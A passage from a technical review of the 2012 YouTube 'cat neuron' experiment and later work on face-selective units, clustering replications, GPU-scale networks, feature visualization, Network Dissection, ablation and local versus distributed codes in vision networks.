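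The experiment has some weaknesses. Removing frames with faces also removes a lot of hair, shoulders and living rooms, and it leaves less training data. Le and colleagues do not say how many frames they removed, and they did not remove an equal number of random frames for comparison. Face detectors also miss some faces, particularly small ones and profiles, so the remaining frames probably still included some faces. They did not run a similar experiment for cats or bodies.

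In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed faces more thoroughly. After an automatic search, two people checked the remaining ImageNet pictures and rejected any with human or other primate faces, including cartoons. The researchers then trained AlexNet to classify the objects in the 662,619 images left and compared it with an ordinary AlexNet. They looked for channels (groups of units that share a filter) that responded more strongly to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object.

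The network trained without faces had two face-selective channels, and the ordinary network had four. In the network trained without faces, these channels' average response to faces was 1.29 times their response to the next-strongest category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. Five more networks trained without faces each developed one or two weakly selective channels. The ordinary network was also trained on about twice as many images, so exposure to faces was not the only difference between the two.

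These findings fit the 2012 result well. Features learned without faces still respond to them somewhat, which may be why Le and colleagues' best unit scored 72.5% even after they removed faces from the training images, 5.5 points more than in the untrained network. Training on faces makes the response much more specific. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* similarly reports that networks fitted to brain responses mostly kept their preference for a category even when the training images did not include it.

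### Changes of size, position and angle

A useful face detector should also respond when a face is larger, shifted or turned to the side. Le and colleagues scaled and shifted ten face images and plotted the face unit's average activation. To test turned faces, they used ten sequences of black-and-white photographs, each showing a different person turning their head by up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the unit is robust to all three kinds of change.

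Ten faces are few for such a conclusion, and an average over ten can hide individual faces to which the unit stops responding. Le and colleagues also did not apply the same changes to other objects. The plots can show that the activation stays high when a face turns, but not whether it stays higher than for a turned vase or a shifted dog, as a detector requires. The tests make it less likely that the unit relied on one rigid template, but they do not give its hit rate for large, small or rotated faces.

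### Face-selective units in untrained networks

The untrained network's low scores suggest that face units require training, but the results of Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* seem to contradict this. They gave AlexNet random weights and examined the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer. Across 100 such networks, an average of 250 units, or about 0.6%, were face-selective.

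Their criterion was very different, however. They used pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if its activation was significantly higher for faces than for each of the other five classes (p < 0.001, rank-sum test). This test ranks the values from two groups together to check whether the groups differ, but two groups can differ significantly and still overlap a great deal.

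With this experiment's 200 pictures per class, a unit passes the test against another class if a random face activates it more than a random picture from that class at least about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Suppose the activations for faces and for other images follow bell curves of equal width. On a test like Le and colleagues', in which 35% of the images are faces, a unit that only just passes would then score about 65.0%, which is 0.2 points better than always answering "no".

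On the same assumption, a unit that scored 67.0%, as in Le and colleagues' untrained network, would easily pass Baek and colleagues' test, at least against distractors like those in the 2012 test. The two results are therefore compatible, because random networks can contain units that have a real preference for faces but are still poor face detectors. The two bell curves would have to be almost three times as far apart to give the trained unit's 81.7% as they would to give the untrained unit's 67.0%.

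Baek and colleagues separated selection from testing more carefully than Le and colleagues. They used 200 pictures per class to choose the units, 40 others to train a support vector machine on the units' activations, and 20 more to test it. The classifier did better than chance even with a single face-selective unit, and with 465 of them it did nearly as well as with the whole layer. The units also kept their preference when faces changed in size, position and angle, although the network was untrained. Tolerance to such changes is therefore weak evidence of learning, at least in a convolutional network like AlexNet, which applies the same filters at every position.

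Later studies cast doubt on how general these preferences are. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, also found units in an untrained AlexNet that seemed selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. Such units made up 14.6% of one layer, compared with 35.7% after training, and the untrained units' preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, found no units in 20 untrained networks that met a much stricter threshold. Some units met a looser threshold, but their preferences did not reliably carry over to new pictures.

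Baek and colleagues had also tested their units on new pictures, and the preference for faces held up, but the new sets contained only faces. The later studies also changed the non-face objects used for comparison, which is a harder test and may explain the disagreement. A similar problem arose with units that seem to respond to a particular number of objects. According to *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), 12.8% of the units in an untrained network passed a common test for this, compared with 9.6% in a trained one, and convincing response curves appeared in untrained networks when the test used too few images.

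Newer networks trained without labels have passed the harder test. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) used one set of pictures to select face units in eight such networks. They then tested the units with two other sets, one of color pictures on white backgrounds and one of black-and-white pictures on scrambled backgrounds. In all eight networks, the units' average response was higher for faces than for any other category in both test sets. In an untrained network of the same design, the preference for faces did not carry over to the test sets.

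## Repeating the test with clustering and with larger networks

Le and colleagues combined a sparse objective, a billion weights and 16,000 processor cores, so their result could not show which of these a face detector needs. Two follow-ups from Ng's group at Stanford give part of the answer. One replaced the objective with simple clustering and used far fewer machines. The other rebuilt the 2012 network on GPU servers and then made it about six times larger.

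### Learning filters and pools by clustering

Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012), in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, collected thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos and shrank them to 128 by 96 pixels in grayscale. They then cut 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels from these images at random positions and scales. Most patches show clutter or fragments of objects. They estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of the patches, or 57,000, contained a well-framed face.

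They learned filters with a version of K-means in which every filter d has length 1 and each patch x may use only one filter, multiplied by a coefficient c. The reconstruction error is smallest when c is the inner product d·x, and it then equals

$$\|c\,d-x\|^2=\|x\|^2-(d\cdot x)^2$$

A patch therefore belongs to the filter whose inner product with it is largest in absolute value. For example, the filter (0.6, 0.8) and the patch (1, 1) give c = 1.4 and an error of 2 − 1.96 = 0.04. After assigning all the patches, the program multiplies each patch by its coefficient, adds up the results for each filter, and rescales each sum to length 1 to get the new filter. It then repeats both steps. This amounts to sparse coding with at most one active element per patch.

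The second step, single-link clustering, sorts the finished filters into pools. The distance between two filters with inner product o is √(2 − 2o). A pool starts with one randomly chosen filter, and any filter closer than a limit τ to at least one member joins it. The pool stops growing when no more filters qualify or when its two most distant members are 1.5 apart. In the second layer τ was 1.0. For example, if filters A and C are at right angles and B lies halfway between them, B is 0.77 from each, so all three can join one pool even though A and C, at 1.41 apart, are too far from each other to join without B. The pool outputs the largest activation among its members.

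Le and colleagues fixed the pools in advance and trained the filters to fit them, whereas Coates and colleagues learned the filters first and then grouped them into pools. Coates and colleagues used a small example to argue that the outcome is much the same. Suppose that two filter outputs, X and Y, share a strength that varies from patch to patch, while a third, Z, varies separately. Rescaling every data point to length 1 puts the points on a sphere, where they concentrate in a belt where X and Y dominate and at two poles where Z does. K-means places filters along the belt and at the poles, and single-link clustering then joins the belt filters into one pool that excludes the poles. This pool responds to any mixture of X and Y, as a pool in the 2012 network would. The argument only works if there are enough filters to fill the belt without wide gaps.

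The first layer had 6,400 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, grouped into 128 pools. Each patch is made up of 16 squares, so applying the pools to every square gives 2,048 numbers per patch. A second run of K-means learned 150,000 filters from these numbers, and another round of single-link clustering pooled those filters. Training took three days on 30 machines with 240 cores in total, and almost all of that time went to learning the 150,000 filters.

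### How well the clustered units detect faces

The test set held tens of thousands of face pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, including shifted and rescaled copies, and several hundred thousand pictures without faces. Coates and colleagues scored each unit by the area under its precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the hit rate, precision is the share of the unit's detections that are correct, and the area is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, while a useless one scores about the share of test pictures that contain faces, which was below 25%. These scores are not comparable with the accuracies that Le and colleagues reported.

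| Detector | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Best K-means filter on whole patches, full training data | about 45% |
| Best K-means filter on whole patches, training data with more faces | 64% |
| Linear classifier trained on labeled pixels | 77% |
| Best pooled second-layer unit | 80% |
| Best second-layer unit | 86% |

K-means found only edges and arcs when run directly on whole patches from the full data. The researchers got something like a face template from pixels only after switching to a smaller set with a higher concentration of faces, and even then the best filter reached only 64%. The two-layer system did far better, even though it learned from the full data. It has both a second layer and pooling, which the pixel filters lack, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

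The labeled classifier was at a disadvantage because a linear classifier on pixels has a single fixed template, which works poorly for faces that vary in size and position. Its lower score shows that a good representation can matter more than labels, but not that labels would have added nothing, since Coates and colleagues did not report a classifier trained with labels on the second-layer units.

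Pooling the second-layer units made the detector more tolerant of changes in position and size, but not more accurate. One pool contained only face-selective units. The YouTube patches that activated it most were nearly all faces, and they varied much more in position and size than those for a single unit. The pool scored 80%, which put it among the ten best units in the network but behind the best unpooled one. Coates and colleagues suspected that the test pictures varied less than the YouTube patches, so the score understated the benefit of this tolerance. Taking the maximum over the pool may also have hurt the score, because a false alarm from any unit can become a false alarm for the whole pool.

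They searched only for faces, the most common object in the thumbnails, so it is unknown whether clustering would also have produced units for cats or bodies. They left finding more object classes to future work.

### The 2012 network on GPU servers

Few laboratories could afford 1,000 machines. GPUs were a cheap alternative, but moving data between them was slow. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) reported in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* that a GPU could compute the gradient for 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, while copying those weights to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. They therefore split a single network among all the GPUs, with each one handling part of the image, and linked the servers with InfiniBand, which was much faster than Ethernet.

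They also changed the layout of the filters so that 128 units share each window of 20 by 20 pixels, with neighboring windows 4 pixels apart. The units still have separate weights, but a GPU can compute all 128 very efficiently in one dense matrix multiplication. With this design, three servers with four GPUs each could train a billion-parameter network in a couple of days. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) put the cost of the hardware at around $20,000, compared with about $1 million for Google's.

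Most of the rest of the design followed the 2012 network, and the training set was again ten million YouTube pictures. But the new network used the same weights for encoding and decoding and kept every filter at length 1, so training could no longer lower the penalty just by rescaling the weights. Coates and colleagues also trained the stages one after another. Training them jointly reached a lower objective value but did not produce better detectors.

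For the face test, they took 13,152 pictures from the collection that Le and colleagues had used and 48,000 distractors from ImageNet, and weighted the results to match the 2012 proportions. They again reported the best unit's accuracy.

| Detector | Faces | Upper bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Best unit, untrained network | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, Le and colleagues' network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
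| Best unit, 1.8 billion parameters | 88.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| Best unit, 11.2 billion parameters | 86.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% |

The 1.8-billion-parameter network did better than the original on faces and bodies and slightly worse on cats. Too many details had changed to say why, but one possible reason is that it was trained on video thumbnails instead of random frames, and thumbnails might show faces more often.

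### Why the larger network did worse

The best units in the 11.2-billion-parameter network, which trained on 16 servers in about three days, were worse in all three tests. For cats, the best unit was only 4.7 points better than always answering "no". Ng (2013) had called large numbers of features "critical" in his January slides, crediting Coates, so this network should have produced better detectors.

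Coates and colleagues called this surprising and did not claim to know the cause. They had kept the smaller network's pooling and contrast normalization and thought adjusting these would probably help. Adding nonlinearities and tuning the settings extensively had improved the scores only slightly. They suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis.

Several other explanations are possible, though the published results cannot decide between them.

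Most of the extra weights went into larger filters, not more units. The number of units per position rose from 8 to 18, a factor of 2.25. In the upper two stages, each filter grew from 20 × 20 × 8 = 3,200 weights to 32 × 32 × 18 = 18,432, a factor of almost 6. Both networks were trained on the same ten million pictures, and the upper stages of the larger one went through them only about twice. Filters at different positions share no weights, so each filter in the larger network's upper stages had to fit nearly six times as many weights to the same number of examples. The larger network may have had too little training.

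Larger filters also make each top-layer unit cover roughly 24 more pixels of the image in each direction. A face of a given size then fills less of the unit's window, so background makes up more of what the unit has to reconstruct.

A third possibility is that the larger network divided faces among more units. Suppose one unit detects 80% of faces with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its accuracy on this test is 0.353 × 0.80 + 0.647 × 0.95, or about 90%. If two units each detect a different half of those faces, with the same false-alarm rate, each scores about 76%. The layer would have lost no information about faces, but best-unit accuracy would have dropped 14 points. A classifier trained on the whole layer could have tested this idea, but Coates and colleagues published only single-unit scores.

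Chance in the choice of test pictures is a weaker explanation, at least for faces. With more than 60,000 pictures, it would typically shift the difference between two such scores by about 0.2 points, and the actual difference was 1.7. But the paper reports only one network of each size, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Later work suggests that the 2013 result was not a fluke. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a large 2023 study with human participants, tested the hypothesis that larger models could devote more units to individual features, which would make single units easier to interpret. It found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made them easier to interpret. The study measured how well people understood units, not how well units detected a category, so it supports the 2013 finding only indirectly.

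A still larger attempt did not settle the matter. Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015), in *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, worked with the Stanford group to train a network of 15 billion parameters on about 99 million Flickr images. They hoped to find other "grandmother neurons", and reported units for aircraft, buildings, cityscapes and text. Their evidence was the five pictures, out of two million, that activated each example unit most. Five pictures give almost no information about how many aircraft a unit misses or what else activates it. Ni and colleagues noticed that the network seemed to pick up distinctive textures, such as the sharp edge of an airplane against a smooth sky. A unit that detects such edges could have the same top five pictures as a unit that detects aircraft.

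### Necessary and unnecessary ingredients

Built-in tolerance to small changes has the best support of the things that a face unit seems to need. The clustering system and both GPU networks pool similar filters, and K-means without pooling did much worse. Ni and colleagues left out pooling because they believed a large enough network would learn the same tolerance from the data, but without selectivity scores for their network, it is unclear whether they were right.

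The object probably also has to appear often in the training data. Removing faces from the 2012 training frames eliminated most of the face unit's improvement from training. In the clustering experiment, even tens of thousands of faces were a tiny fraction of the patches, so the number of examples may matter more than their share of the data.

The evidence that many features are needed is less direct, because Coates, Karpathy and Ng did not repeat the experiment with fewer than 150,000 filters. They expected a small set to ignore rare things such as faces, and their pooling method needs closely spaced filters. The 11.2-billion-parameter network shows that adding weights alone is not enough.

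Clustering also produced face units, so the particular sparse objective of 2012 seems unnecessary. Sparseness in some form may still be essential, however, because K-means also enforces a very sparse code. *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse* (Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) also proved a close connection between K-means on whitened data and independent component analysis, the basis of the 2012 objective.

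The result could also be obtained with 240 cores or three GPU servers instead of 16,000 cores. Coates, Karpathy and Ng concluded that almost any highly scalable version of existing methods would work. This claim was too strong, because the large autoencoders in the 2012 comparison had done no better on faces than a linear filter. Coates left the words "almost any" out of the claim in his thesis.

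These experiments are not independent confirmations. Ng is an author of the 2012 paper and of both Stanford follow-ups, and Le helped with the GPU version. Chen (2016) reports in *The Livermore Brain* that the Livermore laboratory, where Ni and colleagues worked, adapted Stanford's training software. All three Stanford and Google tests also took their faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, so any peculiarity of that collection could have raised all three scores. The clustering experiment gives some evidence against this, because the YouTube patches that most strongly activated its pooled face unit were also nearly all faces. But that check covers only the strongest activations, and a detector's score also depends on the many pictures that activate it moderately.

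## Judging whether a single unit is the right thing to interpret

The face and cat experiments all searched a layer one unit at a time. This is convenient, but units may not be the right things to interpret. Any weighted combination of a layer's units, called a direction, also gives one number per image, and a single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight. A unit deserves special attention only if it is easier to interpret than other directions or the network depends on it more.

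### Top images and activation maximization

The quickest way to guess what a unit detects is to look at the images that activate it most. Le and colleagues published the top 48 test images for their face unit. A unit needs very little selectivity to produce a convincing display like this. Suppose again that the activations for faces and for other images follow bell curves of equal width. The best face unit in the untrained network, which scored only 67.0%, would have about 38 faces in its top 48. The trained cat unit, which probably missed about half of the cats, would have about 47 cats in its top 48.

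Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out other drawbacks. It is unclear how many top images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one matters to the unit. They therefore constructed an image instead of picking one from a collection, a method they called activation maximization:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x)$$

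Here h(x) is the unit's weighted sum before the sigmoid, and ρ fixes the length of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), as in Ng's formula for first-layer units. The program starts from random pixels and uses backpropagation to find how each pixel affects h. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise h, rescales the image to length ρ, and repeats these steps until h barely rises. The network's weights stay fixed.

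In a deep layer, h could have many separate peaks, so different starting points could lead to different images. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit in networks that had learned from unlabeled digits or small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each finished pattern on the other units in the layer, and it mostly activated the unit they had made it for.

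Le and colleagues made the famous picture of a cat's face with a separate optimization program that used the network's finished weights. The program searched for the image that most activated the cat unit, with the sum of the squared pixel values held at 1. The picture is therefore neither a YouTube frame, nor an average of frames, nor an output of the network.

The picture is better evidence than the top photographs in one respect. The optimization did not use the test photographs, so a background typical of the cat collection is unlikely to have produced a cat's face. But the picture shows only the peak of the unit's response, not how the unit responds to ordinary cats or what else activates it. Le and colleagues warn that such a search can get stuck at a local peak, but they do not report whether different starting points gave the same picture. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*,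 a Stanford page about units pretrained with topographic independent component analysis, also shows which changes to the optimal image a unit tolerates.

### How a preferred image can mislead

A single image poorly represents a unit that responds to several kinds of picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a version of AlexNet, which has one output unit for each of its 1,000 classes. The "grocery store" unit has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront seen from the parking lot. Ordinary activation maximization tends to mix fragments of these into one image.

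To separate the facets, they grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters by their activations in a late hidden layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's center and started activation maximization from that average instead of from random pixels. For the "bell pepper" unit, this gave separate pictures of red, green and yellow peppers. For each hidden unit, they clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most, and found that units in higher layers had more facets. The starting image surely influences the result, so the method cannot show which facets matter most, but it does show that one preferred image can be incomplete even when many random starts agree on it.

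Nguyen and colleagues also used penalties that keep the image smooth, because following the slope alone often gives unrecognizable images. Later methods search only among the outputs of a network trained to generate realistic pictures. The results are easier to recognize, but some of their realism comes from the generator. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues tested how well people understand such pictures. They showed volunteers 100 generated images per unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of AlexNet's output units, but for only 4.3% of the units in its last convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in the next layer. People could also agree on the wrong answer. For one hidden unit they agreed on "dogs", but the class with the highest average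 activation was "monitor".

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change its units' preferred images almost at will. They replaced a classifier's output unit for feathers with a unit that has two branches, one carrying the feather unit's activation and the other carrying a donut unit's. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a natural photograph or an artificial image from activation maximization. It shuts off the donut branch for photographs and the feather branch for artificial images, so the new unit responds to feathers in photographs but its preferred image is a donut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

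The second method of Geirhos and colleagues doesn't need this classifier. Preferred images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce, and then take over. All 512 units in one layer ended up with nearly the same preferred image, while the network's accuracy did not change.

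Nobody tampered with the 2012 network, so the result for an ordinary network is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues made preferred images for a classifier's output units and compared the activations these images caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to the preferred image of a cat as to photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. An artificial image can therefore activate the same output unit as a photograph through largely different processing in the earlier layers.

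Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, you can learn almost nothing about its other activations from its maximum and minimum. For example, suppose an input has one pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and two units output x and x¹⁰⁰. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.00003. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the extremes of typical trained units are this uninformative. They recommend using preferred images to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it. For the cat unit, the labeled photographs are stronger evidence than the preferred image, which only supports them.

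### Single units and random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether individual units are special. Let φ(x) be the list of activations in a layer for an image x. The images that activate unit i most are those with the largest inner product of φ(x) and eᵢ, a list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. When Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, the top images also shared visible properties, such as a rounded stroke in the same part of a digit. They concluded that the whole space of activations, rather than the individual units, contains most of the meaning.

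"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared single units with random directions by eye, using a few rows of example images, on a digit network and on AlexNet. It used the 2012 YouTube network, which it called "QuocNet", only for its other topic, adversarial examples. These are images with tiny changes that cause a wrong answer. The experiment trained a car classifier on the network's top layer and found barely visible changes that made it miss cars it had recognized. This shows a weakness in the classifier and the features together, but it doesn't show whether the cat unit is more meaningful than a random direction.

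Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they kept the positions with the top 0.5% of activations and compared these with the marked pixels for each concept:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area that is both active and marked}}{\text{area that is active, marked or both}}$$

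They counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio, added up over the data set, exceeded 0.04. That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share 8% of their area. But the score depends on all the relevant images, not just the top few.

They then rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classified scenes. A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted combination of all of them, while preserving the lengths of activation patterns and the angles between them. Suppose a layer has two units, and a cat gives the activations (1, 0) and a dog gives (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the cat gives (0.71, 0.71) and the dog gives (−0.71, 0.71). The layer still separates cats from dogs, but the second number is now the same for both.

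Randomly rotating a layer's representation cut the number of different concepts detected by single units by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number dropped in both. They also retrained the layers above the rotated one. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without rotating. The information was still usable, but it no longer lined up with single units.

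The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If similar images have similar activations throughout a layer, a random direction will rank them close together, so its top images will look coherent even if the direction has no particular meaning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for one rotated direction all seemed to show heads, but over the whole data set that direction matched heads less well than the best single unit did. The studies also examined different layers and, in part, different networks, so some of the disagreement may be real.

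Network Dissection can recognize only the concepts on its list, so a rotated direction might detect something the method misses. The same limitation applies to the original units, however, so it does not obviously explain a difference of 80%.

### Whether the 2012 objective favors its own axes

AlexNet's units apply their nonlinear function one at a time, which gives training a reason to treat single units differently from mixtures of them. For the 2012 network, one can check this directly from the training objective. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Replace the encoding weights W₁ᵀ with QW₁ᵀ and the decoding weights W₂ with W₂Qᵀ. The reconstruction does not change:

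$$W_2Q^{T}QW_1^{T}x=W_2W_1^{T}x$$

If reconstruction were the only goal, every rotation of the filters would be equally good, and no single filter would deserve special attention.

The sparsity penalty can differ between sets of filters that reconstruct the input equally well. If two filters in separate pools have outputs of 1 and 0 for some image, their penalty is 1 + 0 = 1, ignoring the small constant ε. Rotating the filters by 45 degrees makes both outputs 0.71 and raises the penalty to 1.41. But if the two filters share a single pool, the penalty stays at √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1. With non-overlapping pools, the objective would therefore pick out particular pools but not particular filters within them. The 2012 pools overlap, so a rotation that leaves one pool's output unchanged will generally change the output of its neighbors.

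Not every rotation is possible in that network, because filters at different positions cover different parts of the image. The eight filters at each position cover the same part and could be mixed, but each belongs to a different map. No pool extends over more than one map, so mixing these filters changes the penalty. The objective therefore favors its own axes, which gives some reason to look at single units. But it favors them for keeping few pools active per image, and only a test can show whether the resulting units match faces or cats.

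Le and colleagues compared their best units with image patches and with units in other networks, but not with random directions in the same layer. A fair comparison would search as many random directions as there are units, using the same pictures and thresholds. One could also train a classifier on the whole layer to find the best direction for cats. That direction would almost certainly detect cats better than the best unit, even if the unit is meaningful. For example, if two units each detect cats with 74.8% accuracy and their errors are unrelated, adding their activations would give about 81% under the bell-curve assumption.

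### One unit, several measures

How selective a unit seems depends heavily on the measure. Gale and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden unit in AlexNet that responds to monarch butterflies. They used about 720,000 correctly classified images, of which 1,241 showed monarchs.

| Measure | Result for the monarch unit |
|---|---|
| Share of monarchs among the 60 most activating images | 98% |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
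| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of monarchs above the threshold for the top 60 images | 5% |
| Share of monarchs among all images above the best threshold | about 1% |

The class selectivity index compares the average activation μ for one class with the average for all other images:

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{class}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\text{class}}+\mu_{\text{other}}}$$

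An index of 0.92 means that the average monarch activates the unit 24 times as strongly as the average other image. But the activations for individual monarchs were spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 monarchs did not activate it at all. Even a unit that responds to only one cat in a hundred has a perfect index of 1 if it responds to nothing else. Gale and colleagues found an index above 0.9 in 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined in one layer, but only 14 of the 2,239 had top-60 lists in which more than 90% of the images came from one class.

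The figure in the last row is low mostly because monarchs are rare, appearing in about one in 580 images. The unit's hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by 0.82, which is high, and a later layer that combines it with other units would find it useful. Gale and colleagues are right that it would make a poor monarch detector by itself. They acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology.

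Comparing the 2012 units with later ones also requires care, because the baselines differ. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in a scene classifier that distinguishes airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy. They weighted both groups equally, so guessing gives 50%. In the 2012 tests, always answering "no" gives 64.8%. If the bell-curve assumption holds, equal weighting would give the 2012 face unit about 80% and the cat unit about 72%.

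### Removing units

A unit could detect cats well and still make no difference to the network's output. Researchers test whether a network depends on a unit through ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring what changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity index. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a digit network and −0.428 in a network for small photographs. In the photograph network, removing selective units therefore tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones, mainly because of the early layers. They warned that analyzing highly selective units, or finding their preferred images, may be misleading. They measured selectivity only for the classes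 the network was trained to identify, and left open whether the result holds for other features, such as wheels or fur.

Morcos and colleagues averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide a large effect on a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore looked at each class separately. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points.

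Over half of the units in that layer caused a loss of more than 10 points in some class when removed. A unit's largest loss across 365 classes will partly reflect chance, but Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which were just as likely to produce a large loss by chance. These did less damage to individual classes than the units did. Zhou and colleagues agree with Morcos and colleagues that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but found it a reasonably good guide to its importance for particular classes.

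Bau and colleagues removed small groups of units from a scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They tested how well it recognized ski resorts, giving ski resorts the same weight as all other scenes combined, so guessing would score 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
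| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training images and measured the loss of accuracy on other images, which avoids the circularity of the 2012 test. The results were similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average. Recognizing a ski resort takes more than one unit but not the whole layer.

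Comparable units also appeared in a network trained without labels to generate pictures of churches. Removing 20 units associated with trees eliminated more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. This case is closer to the 2012 network because no labels supplied categories during training.

Ablation can miss a unit's role if another unit duplicates it, because removing either one changes little. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also object that ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit it has learned to depend on, but not whether the network had to learn a selective unit at all. So they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that, in a follow-up, reducing selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic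 image corruptions. This is evidence that class-selective units are not always the best solution, but it does not show that those in an ordinary network are meaningless.

Ablating the original cat unit, by setting its output to zero, would not have changed the training objective, because the network reconstructs its input from the filter outputs, before pooling, and no later layer uses the output of the top units. A meaningful test would need a network with a classifier on top, such as the one Le and colleagues later trained on labeled images, and would measure how much ablating the unit hurts classification of the cat categories. They did not report such a test.

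### Local and distributed codes

Psychologists had long debated a similar question about the brain. They call grandmother cells a local code, with a separate unit for each familiar word or object, and ensemble coding a distributed code.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist and one of Gale's co-authors, defends local codes. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers stresses that the theory covers only familiar things, and that nobody claimed the brain has a cell ready for every new face. His group had trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to recall lists of words. Some units became perfectly selective, activating more strongly for every example of one letter or word than for anything else. Such units did not appear when the network handled only one word at a time.

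Bowers attributes this to a problem with holding several distributed patterns in memory at once. Suppose "cat" activates units 1 and 2, "dog" 3 and 4, "cow" 1 and 3, and "hen" 2 and 4. Then "cat" and "dog" together activate all four units, and so do "cow" and "hen". Separate units for each word would avoid the ambiguity. AlexNet classifies one image at a time and so doesn't face this problem, which would explain why Gale and colleagues found no perfectly selective units in it. But the word networks were much smaller, and they acknowledge that size could also explain the difference.

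In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland objected that Bowers took too narrow a view of what distributed codes can look like. Bowers had treated highly selective brain cells as evidence for local codes, but a distributed code can also have highly selective units if it is sparse, with each unit active for only a few things. By the 2006 estimate for the human medial temporal lobe, a typical cell responds to 50 to 150 different things, which makes it very selective but not local in Bowers's sense.

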